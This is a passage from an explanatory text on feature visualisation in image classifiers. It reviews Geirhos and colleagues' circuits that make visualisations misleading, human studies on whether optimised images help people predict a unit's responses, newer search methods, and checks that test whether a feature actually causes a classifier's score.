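A network can respond to a feature without using it to tell photographs apart. In the worked example where the second pixel is always black in photographs, that pixel accounts for none of the differences between the photographs' scores, but the search still changes it. The inverted image correctly shows that the network is sensitive to the second pixel, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the network sorts photographs.

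Geirhos and colleagues showed how far apart the two can be by deliberately building a network that processes photographs and search images differently. They took GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, and added a small detector E that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by a search. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. The new unit is

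A = R(D − kE) + R(F − k(1 − E)),

where R is the ReLU function and k is a large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During a search, the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its preferred image produces a doughnut. With such circuits on every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could even make the searches produce the *Mona Lisa*.

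Another of their manipulations needs no detector, because searches that maximise a unit usually push its activation far above anything photographs produce. They gave each of 512 units in a ResNet-50 an extra component that stays at zero over the normal range of activations and dominates above it. The searches then returned almost the same picture for every unit, while the network's accuracy didn't change. A search that stops within the normal range might never switch on this component, but it would still set off the detector in the first method.

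Both methods require altering the network. They matter to an outside auditor who can't trust the developer, but they aren't evidence that ordinary networks behave this way. So Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. In each layer, they measured how strongly the activity produced by a class's optimised image correlated with the activity produced by photographs of that class. They rescaled the result so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

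The rescaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the low-similarity layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to optimised cats as to photographs of pizza. An idealised picture need not have the same edges and colours as a photograph, so a low value is unsurprising in the earliest layers, but it is harder to explain in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. The published comparison covers one network and one visualisation method, so a method with a different prior, or a robust classifier, might produce higher similarity.

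One possible remedy is to make agreement with photographs part of the search. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how real photographs of a class activate each channel in a few layers, then adjusts the image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages images that repeat one fragment endlessly, because repetition produces too many high activations. For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that the image for a beak detector doesn't include the grass that often appears behind birds. In the paper's user study, people understood these images better than those from older methods.

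A clearer picture isn't necessarily more faithful, though. The search now copies statistics from photographs of the class, so a feature common in those photographs can appear even if the class score hardly depends on it. The relevance weights should reduce this problem, but they come from another explanation method, which could be wrong. The search also partly builds in the similarity that Geirhos and colleagues measure, so a good result on their test would be weaker evidence than usual.

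### Can people predict what the network will do?

If an image conveys what a unit responds to, seeing it should help people predict the unit's response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this with units in GoogLeNet. Participants saw images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were either optimised images or ImageNet photographs, which the researchers intended as a simple baseline.

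The photographs were more useful, and participants answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with them. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. The test was easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range.

The covering experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* was harder, because both choices were copies of the same photograph with different parts hidden. Participants who saw optimised images got 68% right, but a control group that saw no example images still got 60%. Participants can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky, and always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gave about 63% accuracy.

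| Task | Optimised images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose the more activating photograph | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| same task, one example image | 65% | 73% | not tested |
| choose between two covered copies | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

The optimised images helped, but in the covering task they added only about eight percentage points and did no better than photographs. This counts against the main argument for optimised images, that they isolate the cause of a response. However, the squares had a fixed size and often couldn't cover the relevant feature precisely, which limits how much any example could help.

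*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared networks of different sizes, designs and training methods, and found that none of these factors made individual units easier to interpret. Some of the scores in these comparisons are inflated. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. When scores are measured from these baselines instead of from 50%, the transformer overtakes ResNet-50.

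Colin and colleagues used tasks that don't allow elimination. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and maps of where a feature was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a more general model trained without labels. When other participants described the features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least. People's confidence that they understand an image is therefore poor evidence that they do. Because participants saw the optimised image, photographs and maps together, the study doesn't show how much the optimised image contributed.

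The results may also depend on the search method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated a prediction test with 174 participants and three networks, using both the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert and a newer one called MACO. MACO keeps the strength of each wave pattern at a level typical of photographs and searches only over the patterns' positions. Both the kind of visualisation and the network affected how often participants were right, so a poor result for one method doesn't mean the others would also do poorly.

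### Inverted images as hypotheses

Defenders of these images can accept most of this evidence, because they don't need an image to be a complete explanation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They recommend using it to form a guess, then checking the guess another way.

For one unit in GoogLeNet, the first optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. A search for varied images produced some with no eyes and one with upward curves, so the researchers guessed that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first image was a useful starting point, but it would have been misleading on its own.

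Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend the images for exploration but not for confirmation. The disagreement is mostly about how good the guesses are. In the experiments above, people made equal or better predictions from photographs, so photographs are usually the better starting point for questions about photographs. But they can't show how a network responds to things the dataset doesn't contain. A search can, and if it finds an unrelated image with a high score, that is enough to prove that such an image can get one.

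### Checks a researcher can run

Suppose we guess that a classifier recognises cats by their whiskers. The check that needs the least computation is to repeat the search from many starting images and record each run's final image and score. If only 5% of starts lead to a cat without visible whiskers, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing that kind of image, and it takes 59 runs to reduce the chance below 5%. The starting images should be varied, including noise, plain grey and photographs of other objects. Adding a reward for variety to the search may reveal images that ordinary restarts miss.

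The researcher should also vary the prior. If whiskers appear with a generator but not with a smoothness penalty, they may come from the generator. As a control, the researcher can keep the prior the same and search for a different class, such as "teapot". Anything that appears in both sets of pictures probably isn't specific to cats.

Comparison with photographs should cover the whole range of scores, because the top few can mislead too. Zhou and colleagues point out that a sample of all photographs above a cutoff tends to contain many that barely pass it, and that moving the cutoff slightly can change which photographs are included. They propose instead weighting natural images smoothly, in proportion to exp(βs), where s is the activation and β sets how strongly to favour high values. With β = 1, an image with an activation of 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an activation of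 1. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The layer-by-layer similarity test is also worth running at this stage.

Showing that whiskers cause the score requires changing them in real photographs, which none of these checks does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses whether the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour are necessary, sufficient and specific to it, and the same criteria apply to features in an image. Necessity can be tested by removing the whiskers from many photographs of cats and measuring how far the score falls, and sufficiency by adding whiskers to other animals and checking whether the score rises to the level of a cat's.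 If the scores for "fox" and "otter" rise just as much, the feature isn't specific to cats. Each change needs a control, such as an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture, because any edit can disturb the network. If removing the whiskers lowers the score by 2 and the control edit lowers it by 1.8, the whiskers account for little of the drop.

*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) starts from a photograph and trains a small network to keep as few pixels as possible while ResNet-18 still gives the same label, even with random values in place of the rest. For one photograph of an otter, about 2% of the pixels were enough, mostly on the face and fur, though a different 2% might have worked too. In a photograph of a dog, the method kept part of the leash, which Suhail and colleagues interpret as a shortcut the classifier learned because dogs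 often appear with leashes. One could test this by erasing the leash from many such photographs and checking whether the score for the dog label falls.
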